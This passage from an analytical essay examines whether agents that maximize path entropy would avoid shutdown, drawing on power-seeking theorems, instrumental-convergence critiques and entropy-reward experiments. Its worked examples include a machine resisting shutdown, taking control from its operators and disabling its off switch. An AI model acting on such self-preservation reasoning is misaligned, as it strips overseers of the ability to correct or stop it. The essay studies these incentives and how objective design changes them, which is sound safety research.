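In a slightly larger world, the orderings can reverse. Suppose one door leads to a hall with 1,000 cells, where the agent can enter any cell but never leave it. The other door leads to a room like the right room above, where the agent can move freely between two places. The agent can't go back through either door.

A far-sighted agent with randomly assigned rewards will almost always choose the hall, because 1,000 of the 1,002 places where it could end up are cells in the hall, and each place is equally likely to be the best. The hall's POWER at γ = 1 is 1000/1001, compared with 2/3 for the room. A path-entropy maximizer gains ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from choosing a cell, but only once. The room gives it ln 2 nats at every step, so the room's total passes the hall's after ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the room is worth 69 nats, so the agent goes there.

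The average-reward theorem gives this result when the larger set consists of dead ends. Ordinary agents want many options because one of them is likely to be very good, and once they find it, they take it and give up the others. A path-entropy maximizer would never knowingly give up its options for a place with no choices, however good that place was by some other standard.

Turner's thesis also describes an AI that a person gives an objective only after a delay. While it waits, the AI does best by remaining able to serve a range of plausible objectives. Once it learns the actual objective, it pursues it and uses up options along the way. A path-entropy maximizer behaves rather like this AI during the wait, but it never receives an objective.

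The two measures also value additional options differently. Going from 100 freely available final states to 1,000 raises POWER only from 0.990 to 0.999 with uniform random rewards, because the best of 100 draws is already close to the maximum. If the agent can move among those states at will, its path entropy per step rises from 4.6 to 6.9 nats, and it has no upper limit as more states are added. An ordinary agent with bounded rewards like these therefore has little reason to fight for a thousandth option. A path-entropy maximizer has more reason to, though its gain from each added option also shrinks because entropy grows logarithmically.

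Turner and colleagues make a related comparison between POWER and empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its later observations. In a deterministic environment, the empowerment of a state over $n$ steps is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could reach at the end of those steps. In one of their examples, this number depends on whether $n$ is even or odd, so empowerment does not converge as $n$ grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one clearly gives more control. From that state, the agent can choose the middle and final stages independently and so collect a reward at each, whereas from the other its first move limits where it can go next.

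Path entropy distinguishes these two states, as POWER does. Suppose there are two places at each stage, and the first move from the weaker state determines the second. The weaker state then has two possible paths and the other state has four, so their path entropies are ln 2 and ln 4, while empowerment is ln 2 for both. Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole trajectories instead of endpoints could repair empowerment, which would bring it closer to path entropy.

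Noise attracts an agent that values state entropy, but it doesn't raise POWER or empowerment. A room that moves the agent randomly between two places, whatever the agent does, has a POWER of 1/2 under uniform random rewards, the same as shutdown.

### Why the theorems do not cover a path-entropy maximizer

The goals that the theorems count are reward functions on states, which give a state the same value however the agent behaves there. Path entropy is not among them, because action entropy depends on how the agent chooses, so the same state can score differently under different policies.

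No reward function on states can replace the path-entropy objective. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the optimal policy gives every available action some probability. If that policy were also optimal for a reward function, every available action would have to be optimal in every state, since otherwise the agent could do better by dropping the worse ones. Every policy would then be optimal for that reward function, including one that goes directly to shutdown.

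Turner and Tadepalli's later theorems apply more widely because they don't require optimal behavior. Their central condition is retargetability. A decision procedure takes some adjustable input, such as a reward function. It is retargetable from death to survival if a fixed rearrangement of that input turns every setting that favors death into one that favors survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all rearrangements of any given setting, at least half of those that favor either outcome favor survival. If $n$ distinct rearrangements work, the settings that favor survival outnumber those that favor death by at least $n$ to one. The tendency therefore gets stronger as more outcomes depend on staying alive.

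A path-entropy maximizer has no such input. It doesn't use rewards, so reassigning them among states doesn't change its behavior. Turner and Tadepalli discuss a simpler case, a Pac-Man that ignores the reward function and picks one of the three endings at random. It survives two times out of three under every reward function, so no reward function needs rearranging to make it favor survival, and it is "trivially" retargetable. An agent that always chooses death also ignores its input, but it isn't retargetable. Determining which of these agents a path-entropy maximizer resembles requires first working out whether it avoids shutdown, and the theorem then adds nothing.

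Whether an agent tends to stay alive also depends on whether its goal concerns outcomes or immediate actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has five possible first moves, and suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If rewards are attached to the moves themselves, most reward assignments favor one of the four fatal moves, but if rewards are attached to what happens much later, most favor climbing down.

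Even a path-entropy maximizer that counts only action entropy would climb down, because that move leads to many later choices. Without foresight (γ = 0), it would do no better than the first agent, because it would pick evenly among the five moves and die four times out of five.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better algorithms are more retargetable because they discover more of the available outcomes. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never finds its way out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. They suggest that today's agents may fail to resist shutdown only because they can't learn such complicated behavior, though they acknowledge that this is speculative.

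### Ranking options without knowing the goal

The reward-based theorems assume that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards collected step by step. Tarsney (2025) drops that assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to see how much of the thesis remains. Tarsney's agent faces a finite decision tree and maximizes expected utility, with utilities assigned at random to the final outcomes. "At random" means only that no outcome gets special treatment in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes. The agent's power is the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it can bring about.

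Power is a convergent goal in this setting. If one option gives the agent all the lotteries that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. With a little idealization, survival fits this pattern, because a dead agent has only one lottery, which it could also have had by staying alive and doing nothing.

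Most real choices aren't like that, because each option gives up something that another would have kept. Tarsney proves that in such cases there may be no answer to which option a random agent will prefer. The proof's example has ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1 in 4, with each of the rest at 1 in 12. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Without knowing which sort of agent it is, we can't say which option gives it more of the power it wants. Any complete ranking of options by power will therefore fail to predict some agents.

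Path entropy does not have this gap, because it lets us compare any two options once we know the weights and the discount factor. Both options here offer ten actions, so if nothing follows the choice, both have an action entropy of ln 10 nats, and an agent that values only action entropy is indifferent. The outcomes have 2.197 nats of entropy under the first option and 2.210 under the second, so an agent that also values state entropy very slightly prefers the second.

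Path entropy can rank every option only because it is a particular goal. Tarsney's result limits what we can predict about agents whose goals we don't know, and if we knew an agent's utility function, we could rank its options too. Specifying the goal makes the argument about path-entropy maximizers more definite than the argument from instrumental convergence, but also narrower, because it yields predictions only for machines built to maximize path entropy.

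Tarsney also finds that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, would tempt almost any agent. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent wants, the thesis may predict little. The path-entropy argument for shutdown avoidance doesn't depend on the prospect of such power, since it applies even to a machine with only a few possible moves.

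### When a means becomes the end

An ordinary agent needs to survive only as a means to its goal. If it wants coffee delivered, it needs to keep running until it has delivered the coffee, and it may have no reason to object to being turned off afterward. For a path-entropy maximizer, staying on is closer to being part of the goal itself, because it can add to its score only while it is running.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that reward a means as though it were an end. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward, which it can try to leave, succeeding with only a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step and can move to the goal. Reaching the goal gives it a large reward $M$, after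 which it returns to the common state.

If ε = 1/100 and $M$ = 100, an agent that keeps moving averages a reward of about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because reaching it is a good sign. An agent that keeps moving then averages about 1.03, while one that stops in the intermediate state gets 5 at every step. An agent that maximizes this mistaken reward therefore stops there and never reaches the goal. Its average under the true reward is −1, the worst possible.

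Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and end produces this result in their example if the goal's reward is large enough and returning to the goal takes long enough. This happens because the agent can't revisit the goal often but can easily remain in a state that is valuable only as a step toward the goal. They point to an experiment in which an agent that learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function based on human judgments climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to its goal and stayed there.

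Having many open options fits the second of these features well. States with many options are often easy to remain in, and remaining in them accomplishes little of what most people want from a machine. A designer who used path entropy as a proxy for general usefulness, hoping that the agent would eventually do something with its options, should expect to be disappointed. This is an argument by analogy, since the theorem covers only the three-state example and rewards attached to states. It also doesn't apply to researchers who propose path entropy as the actual goal of behavior, because on their view the agent has no further goal to miss.

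Marklund and colleagues also apply their point to shutdown. If a person wants an agent to shut itself down, but the reward function mistakenly rewards steps toward shutdown, the agent may stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps. They distinguish this from the usual worry about instrumental convergence because here the agent treats staying on as an end in itself.

The distinction affects how a designer can address shutdown avoidance. If an agent values survival only as a means, giving it a task with a definite end can leave it no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done. A path-entropy maximizer never finishes, so its designer would have to change what the objective counts or the value it assigns to being off.

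## The case that dangerous power-seeking does not follow

A machine could avoid shutdown for centuries without harming anyone. Sceptics about AI catastrophe build on this point, arguing that the usual case for alarm supports only modest claims, such as that power would be useful to most machines, and that people wrongly take it as a reason to expect machines to overthrow humanity.

The philosophers who developed these objections were considering agents with ordinary goals. Some fail when the agent's only goal is to maximize path entropy, and others work just as well.

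### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
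- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In stating the thesis, Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Thorstad thinks this inference fails because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad could use money for many projects but also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain. Inferring Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even bigger step, since most people who want money or influence don't want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

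A path-entropy maximizer has no second goal to restrain it. It might fully understand what people consider wrong, but it would use that knowledge only to predict how they will react. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and the model refused on moral grounds. A path-entropy maximizer might give the same answer if refusing kept more options open.

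For this agent, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit are almost the same claim, because it will pursue any increase in its options that produces a net gain in path entropy. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow as easily. It also requires that disempowering people would open more paths to the agent than it closed, and the definition of path entropy doesn't determine whether that is true.

### What shuffled values can tell us

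Turner and colleagues' theorems describe what is optimal under most ways of reassigning rewards to states. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

Thorstad's example uses their graph with a junction, a shutdown state and two rooms. The graph has eight states, counting the entrance to each room as a separate state. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two places in the left room at 2 each, the two in the right room at 1 each, and the junction and entrances at 0. Written as a list, its value function is (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1). This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the agent goes to the right room, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, the agent goes to the left.

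There are 1,680 ways to distribute these eight numbers over the states. By a separate count, shutdown is the single best long-run outcome in 321 of them, or 19%. In the other 81%, staying on is at least as good as shutting down, but the agent with the original values still shuts itself down.

Thorstad argues that whether an agent was just lucky to get its values, and would have got a different arrangement with slightly different training, depends on how agents acquire values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it wasn't luck that kept Thorstad from having them. Adding blackmail and murder to the available acts creates many more arrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad much more likely to commit one.

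One response is to count only the goals that training could plausibly produce. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Krakovna and Kramar took this approach in 2023 and argued that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that the agent learns such a goal.

The argument about path entropy doesn't need this defense. A path-entropy maximizer's objective counts options, so its behavior at the junction depends on how many paths lie beyond each exit, and we don't have to ask what it would do with other values. Thorstad's point still applies to how an agent would come to have this objective. If training reliably steers agents away from rearranged values, it would presumably also steer them away from caring only about variety. So the argument isn't a forecast of what training in general will produce.

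### What random desires make likely

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what would follow. The agent in the paper, called Sia, is superintelligent and maximizes expected utility. A function gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow assumes that:

- our expectation of this number is the same for every world;
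- values above and below that average are equally likely;
- learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

The worlds are detailed enough to include Sia's own choices, so Sia can care about how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. Gallow finds three biases that can appear when there are more options or later choices.

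The first is toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to stay near the middle, while a certain outcome is more often the best or the worst of the options. If the numbers come from the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2} ,$$

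where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia takes act $A$. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance 38% of the time and the one that leaves most to chance 29% of the time.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and can change its desires beforehand so that it would choose the first. If it keeps its present desires, it can have whichever prize it now prefers. Sia is then choosing between the better of two random worlds and a single random world. If the values of all three worlds follow the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against the wider principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent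 to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is toward choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and their values come from the same distribution, today's prize has a 10% chance of being the best, so Sia waits 90% of the time.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what Sia would choose afterward. A choice can also remain unlikely despite a bias toward it. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion favor round numbers, but very few will say 500,000,000.

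Gallow disagrees with Tarsney, who does find a tendency toward survival, partly because Tarsney treats dying and staying alive but idle as the same outcome. For Gallow these can be different worlds, and Sia might prefer the one in which it dies. Tarsney also points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

### Keeping options and maximizing them

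Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk losing them. At each stage, Sia can stop, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same decision again. Far more complete plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if Sia picks a plan in advance and sticks to it, it will probably play.

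A path-entropy maximizer would play much less often. Suppose that after taking the safe option it has four moves at every step forever, that only action entropy counts, and that each choice takes effect one step later. Solving the value equation for this game gives the following chances of playing in the first round:

| Discount factor | Chance of playing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 4.4% |
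| 0.99 | 1 in 27 billion |

The maximum occupancy principle weights each future choice by the probability that the agent survives to make it. Sia, like other agents with ordinary goals, values extra choices only for the worlds they might lead to. For a path-entropy maximizer, there is by definition no difference between keeping options and maximizing them, though it will still take a risk if the extra paths are worth it.

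Clark answers Gallow without averaging over goals. Shutting an agent down too early hinders any goal that takes time to achieve. Clark concedes, however, that this shows only an incentive, and that an incentive of unknown size doesn't predict what the agent will do. The value equation gives the size of the incentive to avoid shutdown, which is very large for far-sighted agents. It can't give the size of an incentive to overthrow humanity until someone specifies how people affect the machine's paths.

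### Avoiding shutdown without disempowering people

Thorstad calls another objection "premise shifting." In the argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance explains why switching off a machine that was trying to disempower humanity might not work. It doesn't show that the machine would try to disempower humanity in the first place.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but their theorems don't prove it. Thorstad considers two arguments for the conjecture. The first is that an agent must take as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and removing people could close some options, since, as Gallow notes, the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The second appeals to the agent's desire for power. In the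 theorems, though, power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help humanity or save the whales.

A path-entropy maximizer can't have benevolent goals of that kind, so it is less reassuring than Thorstad's agents. But avoiding shutdown still does not imply disempowering people. Clark lists several ways an agent might deal with people who can override it, including removing them, complying with them, influencing them and making itself indispensable. Whether it chooses a given option depends on what the agent would lose by it.

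Whether a machine that maximizes path entropy takes control from its operators can depend on how many moves they make possible and how likely they are to shut it down. Suppose the machine has four moves at every step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and its operators have a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of switching it off for good. If only action entropy counts, its position is worth 126 nats. If it could take control without losing any entropy in the process, that would rise to 139 nats, so it would almost certainly do so. Now suppose the operators do maintenance that gives the machine a fifth move, and they would stop if it took control. Staying under their control is then worth 146 nats, and the machine leaves them in charge. If the risk of shutdown rises above about 1 in 615 per step, taking control becomes the better choice again.

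The machine might also find a way to disable the switch and still be maintained. Clark argues that an agent can make an override less likely without harming anyone, and that in the extreme case people would keep a formal right to intervene that they could never use. Losing control of the machine would be a kind of disempowerment, but people wouldn't necessarily lose control of everything else, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

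### Almost nobody builds these agents

The published path-entropy maximizers, including those of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote and those of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, exist only in small simulations. People who pay for a machine usually want it to do a particular task, and maximizing path entropy gives it no reason to do that task.

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad complained that the theorems don't account for designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. That complaint applies strongly here because even if a path-entropy maximizer would be dangerous, it poses little danger to the public while nobody has a reason to deploy one.

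Some researchers train agents with entropy as the only objective, at least for a time. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) studies agents that explore when rewards are rare or absent, and one of its two objectives is the entropy of whole trajectories, a form of path entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that research on pure exploration usually treats it as preparation for a later stage, when the agent gets a reward function. During the exploration stage, the argument that the agent would avoid shutdown could apply in full if the agent's model includes the off switch.

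More often, designers add an entropy term to a reward for doing a task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say the task reward remains the main influence on behavior in such systems. But the entropy term can still reward an agent for continuing. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) found this effect with soft actor-critic, a popular learning algorithm.

Their simplest test is a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 points for each step it spends before reaching the right end, and finishes when it gets there, so it should go straight to the end. With an entropy weight of 0.2, however, moving randomly earns it about 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14 points per step. It therefore gains about 0.09 points for every step it delays, and in training it hardly ever finished. When the algorithm could adjust the weight, the agent eventually learned to finish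 every time, but it took longer.

Yu and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated two-legged robot that was supposed to walk to a distant point. At one stage of training, it did the splits and stayed on the ground, which let it collect entropy rewards until time ran out. The robot took a long time to unlearn this, even after the entropy reward had become very small.

A path-entropy maximizer avoids absorbing states because it receives entropy rewards while an episode continues and none after it ends. This effect can reverse when actions are continuous, because entropy can then be negative, and an agent penalized for it may end the episode too early.

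Designers can remove the effect without giving up randomness. In one version, Yu and colleagues used entropy only when updating the agent's policy and left it out of the estimates of future value. In another, they adjusted the entropy reward so that it averaged zero. Both versions learned the five-position task well, and the first also did best on the harder walking task.

The argument about path entropy carries over to ordinary reinforcement learning only in a weak form. An agent that counts future entropy as a reward has some incentive to keep running, and its strength depends on the size of the entropy reward relative to the task reward. It doesn't follow that the agent will gather resources without limit or resist its operators. In these experiments, the agents delayed finishing a task or lay on the ground, and nobody tried to switch them off.

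The shutdown tests that Schlatter and colleagues ran on language models don't fill this gap in the evidence, because they didn't measure whether the models valued the variety of their own futures. Clark considers it an open question whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

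## What counts as a path, and what value shutdown receives

Even a pure path-entropy maximizer need not treat shutdown as undesirable. In the calculations so far, a running machine had a positive value and a switched-off one had zero. Those values depend on whose futures the modeler counts and how the modeler scores them, not just on the goal of keeping futures open. Other choices, some of them quite natural, make the same machine indifferent to shutdown or even make it prefer shutdown.

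### The machine's paths and the world's paths

A machine that is off makes no more choices, but the world around it still changes as people walk through the room and the weather shifts. If those futures count as paths, shutdown leaves more than one path.

The 2013 definition does count some of them, because it covers the whole system, not just the parts that the force acts on. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that adaptive agents in general might maximize the diversity of the future paths "of their worlds".

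Everything outside the system is its environment. The environment can make the system less predictable, but the environment's own variety adds nothing to the path entropy. The definition doesn't specify where the system ends. If a modeler treats a warehouse robot as the system, switching it off leaves little variety. If the system is the whole warehouse, including its staff and forklifts, switching off the robot removes one of many sources of variety.

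The weight β has a similar effect in the maximum occupancy principle. When β is positive, the agent is rewarded for unpredictable changes in anything its state description includes, even changes the agent didn't cause.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Set α = β = 1, and suppose that a running machine has four moves at every step and holds its surroundings perfectly steady. Its path entropy grows by ln 4 per step. Once it is off, nobody tidies up, and the surroundings take one of eight equally likely forms at every step, which is worth ln 8. Shutdown now has the higher value. If the machine chooses once between complying and resisting, as in the earlier example, the probability of complying is

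$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + (4/8)^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}} .$$

The machine complies 99.8% of the time at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 0.99 it resists only about once in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> decisions. Raising γ, which gives the future more weight, therefore makes this machine more compliant, although it made the earlier machine more resistant.

The machine could instead stay on and stop tidying. Its four possible moves and the eight possible outcomes in its surroundings would then give 32 combinations per step.

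| Situation | Path entropy per step | Total at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and tidying | ln 4 = 1.39 nats | 139 nats |
| Switched off | ln 8 = 2.08 nats | 208 nats |
| Running without tidying | ln 32 = 3.47 nats | 347 nats |

A machine with this option prefers to stay on exactly as strongly as when only its own choices counted. The surroundings contribute ln 8 per step whether the machine is on or off, so their contribution cancels. The ratio in the formula becomes 32/8 = 4, and the chance of compliance at γ = 0.9 returns to 1 in 262,145.

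The reply assumes that the machine can leave the world alone while it runs, which isn't always true. An industrial robot might work in a cell whose gate stays locked whenever the robot has power, so people can come in and move things around only when it is off. The robot can't, by staying on and sitting still, get both the variety of its own possible moves and the variety that people create. It might therefore prefer to be off, at least until it finds a way to open the gate. Kiefer's objection that death raises the entropy of the whole physical system is a more extreme case, since an organism can't keep its body together and also let its atoms scatter.

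A modeler can also count the world's paths inconsistently. In the grid that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used, the two food sources empty and refill at random whether or not the agent is alive, which generates about 1 nat of entropy per step. This entropy would cancel if the modeler counted it both before and after the agent's death. But if the model assigns zero to death, the entropy counts only while the agent is alive, so the agent gets about one extra nat per step for surviving, even though it does not cause the randomness. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote avoid this by setting β = 0 in their simulations, but combining a zero for death with a positive β would exaggerate the agent's incentive to survive.

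### Why zero is the worst possible score

With β = 0, the argument that an agent would resist shutdown depends on zero being a bad score. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that zero is the lowest possible score in their finite models. The entropy of a choice among discrete options is never negative, so staying alive never reduces the total. In their four-room world, with at most nine actions and γ = 0.99, every state has a value between 0, the value of death, and ln 9 / 0.01, or about 220 nats.

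The same thing happens with ordinary rewards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied idealized agents that maximize reward in any environment a computer could simulate. They define death as when the environment stops sending the agent anything, and prove that such an agent behaves as if it had entered an absorbing state with a reward of zero, even if nobody programs that zero in.

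If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows exactly how its environment works avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that some other action has a nonzero value. If rewards are always negative, the agent takes an immediately fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it changes them because the constant applies only while the agent is alive.

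A path-entropy maximizer is just as sensitive. Suppose the machine with four free moves incurs a fixed penalty for each step it runs, and the penalty stops at shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 nat per step, it complies only about once in 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> decisions. At ln 4, or 1.39 nats, it is indifferent and complies half the time. At 2 nats it almost always complies. If the machine could never be switched off, none of these penalties would affect its behavior.

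Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ran into a version of this problem with the active inference agent that they used for comparison. That agent minimizes a cost, so a zero for death means that dying is free. With the zero in place, and with its choices fairly random, the agent rated a nearly starved state as better than a well-fed one. Its stated preferences treated running out of energy as a one-in-a-million outcome, which implies a cost of 1,382 for death at γ = 0.99. With that figure, the agent lived much longer but became rigid and covered little of the grid. They settled on 100, which let it both survive and explore. (When the agent's choices had almost no randomness, the figure made little difference.)

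### When entropy is negative

Entropy is never negative for choices among separate options, but it can be negative when an action can take any value in a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A machine that picks uniformly at random from a range of width $w$ has an entropy of ln $w$, which is negative when $w$ is less than 1.

So the sign can depend on the units. Suppose a machine steers uniformly at random within a range of 10 degrees. Measured in degrees, its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats per step. In radians, the same range is about 0.175 wide, and the entropy is −1.75 nats. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total over an endless run is 230 nats in degrees and −175 in radians. If shutdown has a value of zero in both cases, a machine that maximizes the total in degrees avoids shutdown and one that maximizes it in radians seeks it, although both can make the same movements.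 Yu and colleagues also give a small range of actions as an example of how an agent comes to end its episodes too early.

The length of a time step can flip the sign too. In Kappen's analysis of the 2013 force, random noise pushes the system at every step, and the entropy of one step depends on the size of the push. With one coordinate and noise of unit strength, it is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\, dt) ,$$

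where $dt$ is the length of the step. At $dt$ = 1 this is 1.42 nats, and at $dt$ = 0.01 it is −0.88. The sign changes at a step of about 0.06. As the steps shrink toward continuous time, the entropy of each step falls without limit. Kappen concludes that the continuous definition is incomplete unless it compares the system's paths with those of some reference process, which the 2013 paper doesn't specify.

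None of this changes the conclusion for machines that choose among separate options, as most of the published path-entropy maximizers do. But the claim that "path entropy is always good, and shutdown has none" holds only for that class of models. For a robot with continuous controls, someone has to choose the units and the value assigned to being off, and those choices can determine whether the robot avoids being switched off.

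### What imitation learning found

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, had already encountered the problem of giving endings a value of zero. In one common method, a classifier called a discriminator tries to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for fooling it. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that these systems assigned zero reward to everything after an episode ended, often without their designers intending it.

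One standard formula for the learner's reward gives only positive values, so any step is better than ending the episode, whatever the expert did. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves through three states in a row, and the episode ends at the third, which is the goal. A learner could instead step back from the second state to the first and then repeat the route. Stepping back earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it, but it lets the learner collect the reward for the first step twice. With their numbers and γ = 0.99, the detour earns about 37% more than copying the expert.

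Another standard formula gives only negative rewards, so the learner ends the episode as soon as it can. The 2020 paper *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* calls these two problems survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the implicit zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues also learn a reward for the absorbing state. They train the discriminator on what follows the end of the expert's episodes, so ending can be good or bad depending on whether the expert did it. If the absorbing state earns $r$ per step, entering it adds $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ to the score instead of zero. The 2020 paper on neutral rewards notes that this approach is limited because an episode can end in several ways, and only some of them may count as finishing the task. An off switch raises the same difficulty, since a machine might also stop because it has broken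 down or run out of power, and a single value for "ended" would treat all of these alike.

This work also affects how much the survival experiments can show. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a learner can often do well at a survival task because its reward is always positive, whatever the discriminator has learned. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, therefore includes a pair of tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. Each step earns +1 in one task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should stop early. An algorithm biased toward long episodes does very well on the first task but fails the second.

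The path-entropy experiments with starvation, predators and falling robots all resemble the task with +1. They show that the agents can plan well enough to stay alive, and that they do so in varied ways. But almost any positive score per step would also give an agent a reason to stay alive, so their survival isn't strong evidence for anything special about path entropy.

### Scoring choices against a default

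A relative entropy objective, which scores the agent's choices against a default policy $\pi_0$, removes the advantage of being alive in a more systematic way. The score at each step is

$$-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} .$$

This is zero if the agent follows the default exactly and negative otherwise. The best possible total is therefore zero, and the agent can reach it from any state by following the default from then on. Every state therefore has the same value, including an absorbing state, where the agent has only one action and can't depart from the default.

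The value equation gives the same answer. With α = 1, β = 0 and no outside reward, it becomes

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\, \exp\left[\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] .$$

If $V$ is zero everywhere, each exponential equals 1. The default probabilities add up to 1, and ln 1 = 0, so the equation holds. The best policy weights each action's default probability by 1, so it is the same as the default policy.

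The machine at the off switch now complies with whatever probability the default assigns to complying. If the default is split evenly between complying and resisting, the machine complies with 50% probability, regardless of how far ahead it looks, how many moves the room allows, or how likely resistance is to work. If the default is instead split evenly at every step among four ordinary moves and switching off, the machine switches itself off after five steps on average. The corresponding path-entropy maximizer lasted about a million steps at γ = 0.9. But if the default assigns no probability to complying, the machine never complies. This agent is indifferent to shutdown, which is different from being willing to accept it. That matters to anyone who hopes to use the objective as a safety measure.

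A small change to the default makes the agent prefer survival again. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a default that picks evenly from the same list of actions in every state, including absorbing states. If the list has nine actions, an agent with only one left scores −ln 9 at every step after death, which totals about −220 nats at γ = 0.99. A living agent with nine free moves can score zero. All values are 220 nats lower than under the maximum occupancy principle, so the preferences are the same. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this version hard to justify because it compares a dead agent with a default that takes actions a dead agent can't take.

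The machine's behavior depends on the difference between its scores for running and for shutdown. The penalty for running changes that behavior because it lowers only the running score. The fixed list lowers both scores by the same amount, so it has no effect on behavior. The phrase "maximize path entropy" doesn't determine what that difference should be.

Kappen's suggested fix for the 2013 force leads to a similar result. It compares the system's paths with a reference process, which turns the entropy into a penalty for steering. The penalty is lowest when the system follows the reference process without steering.

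### A switch beyond the horizon

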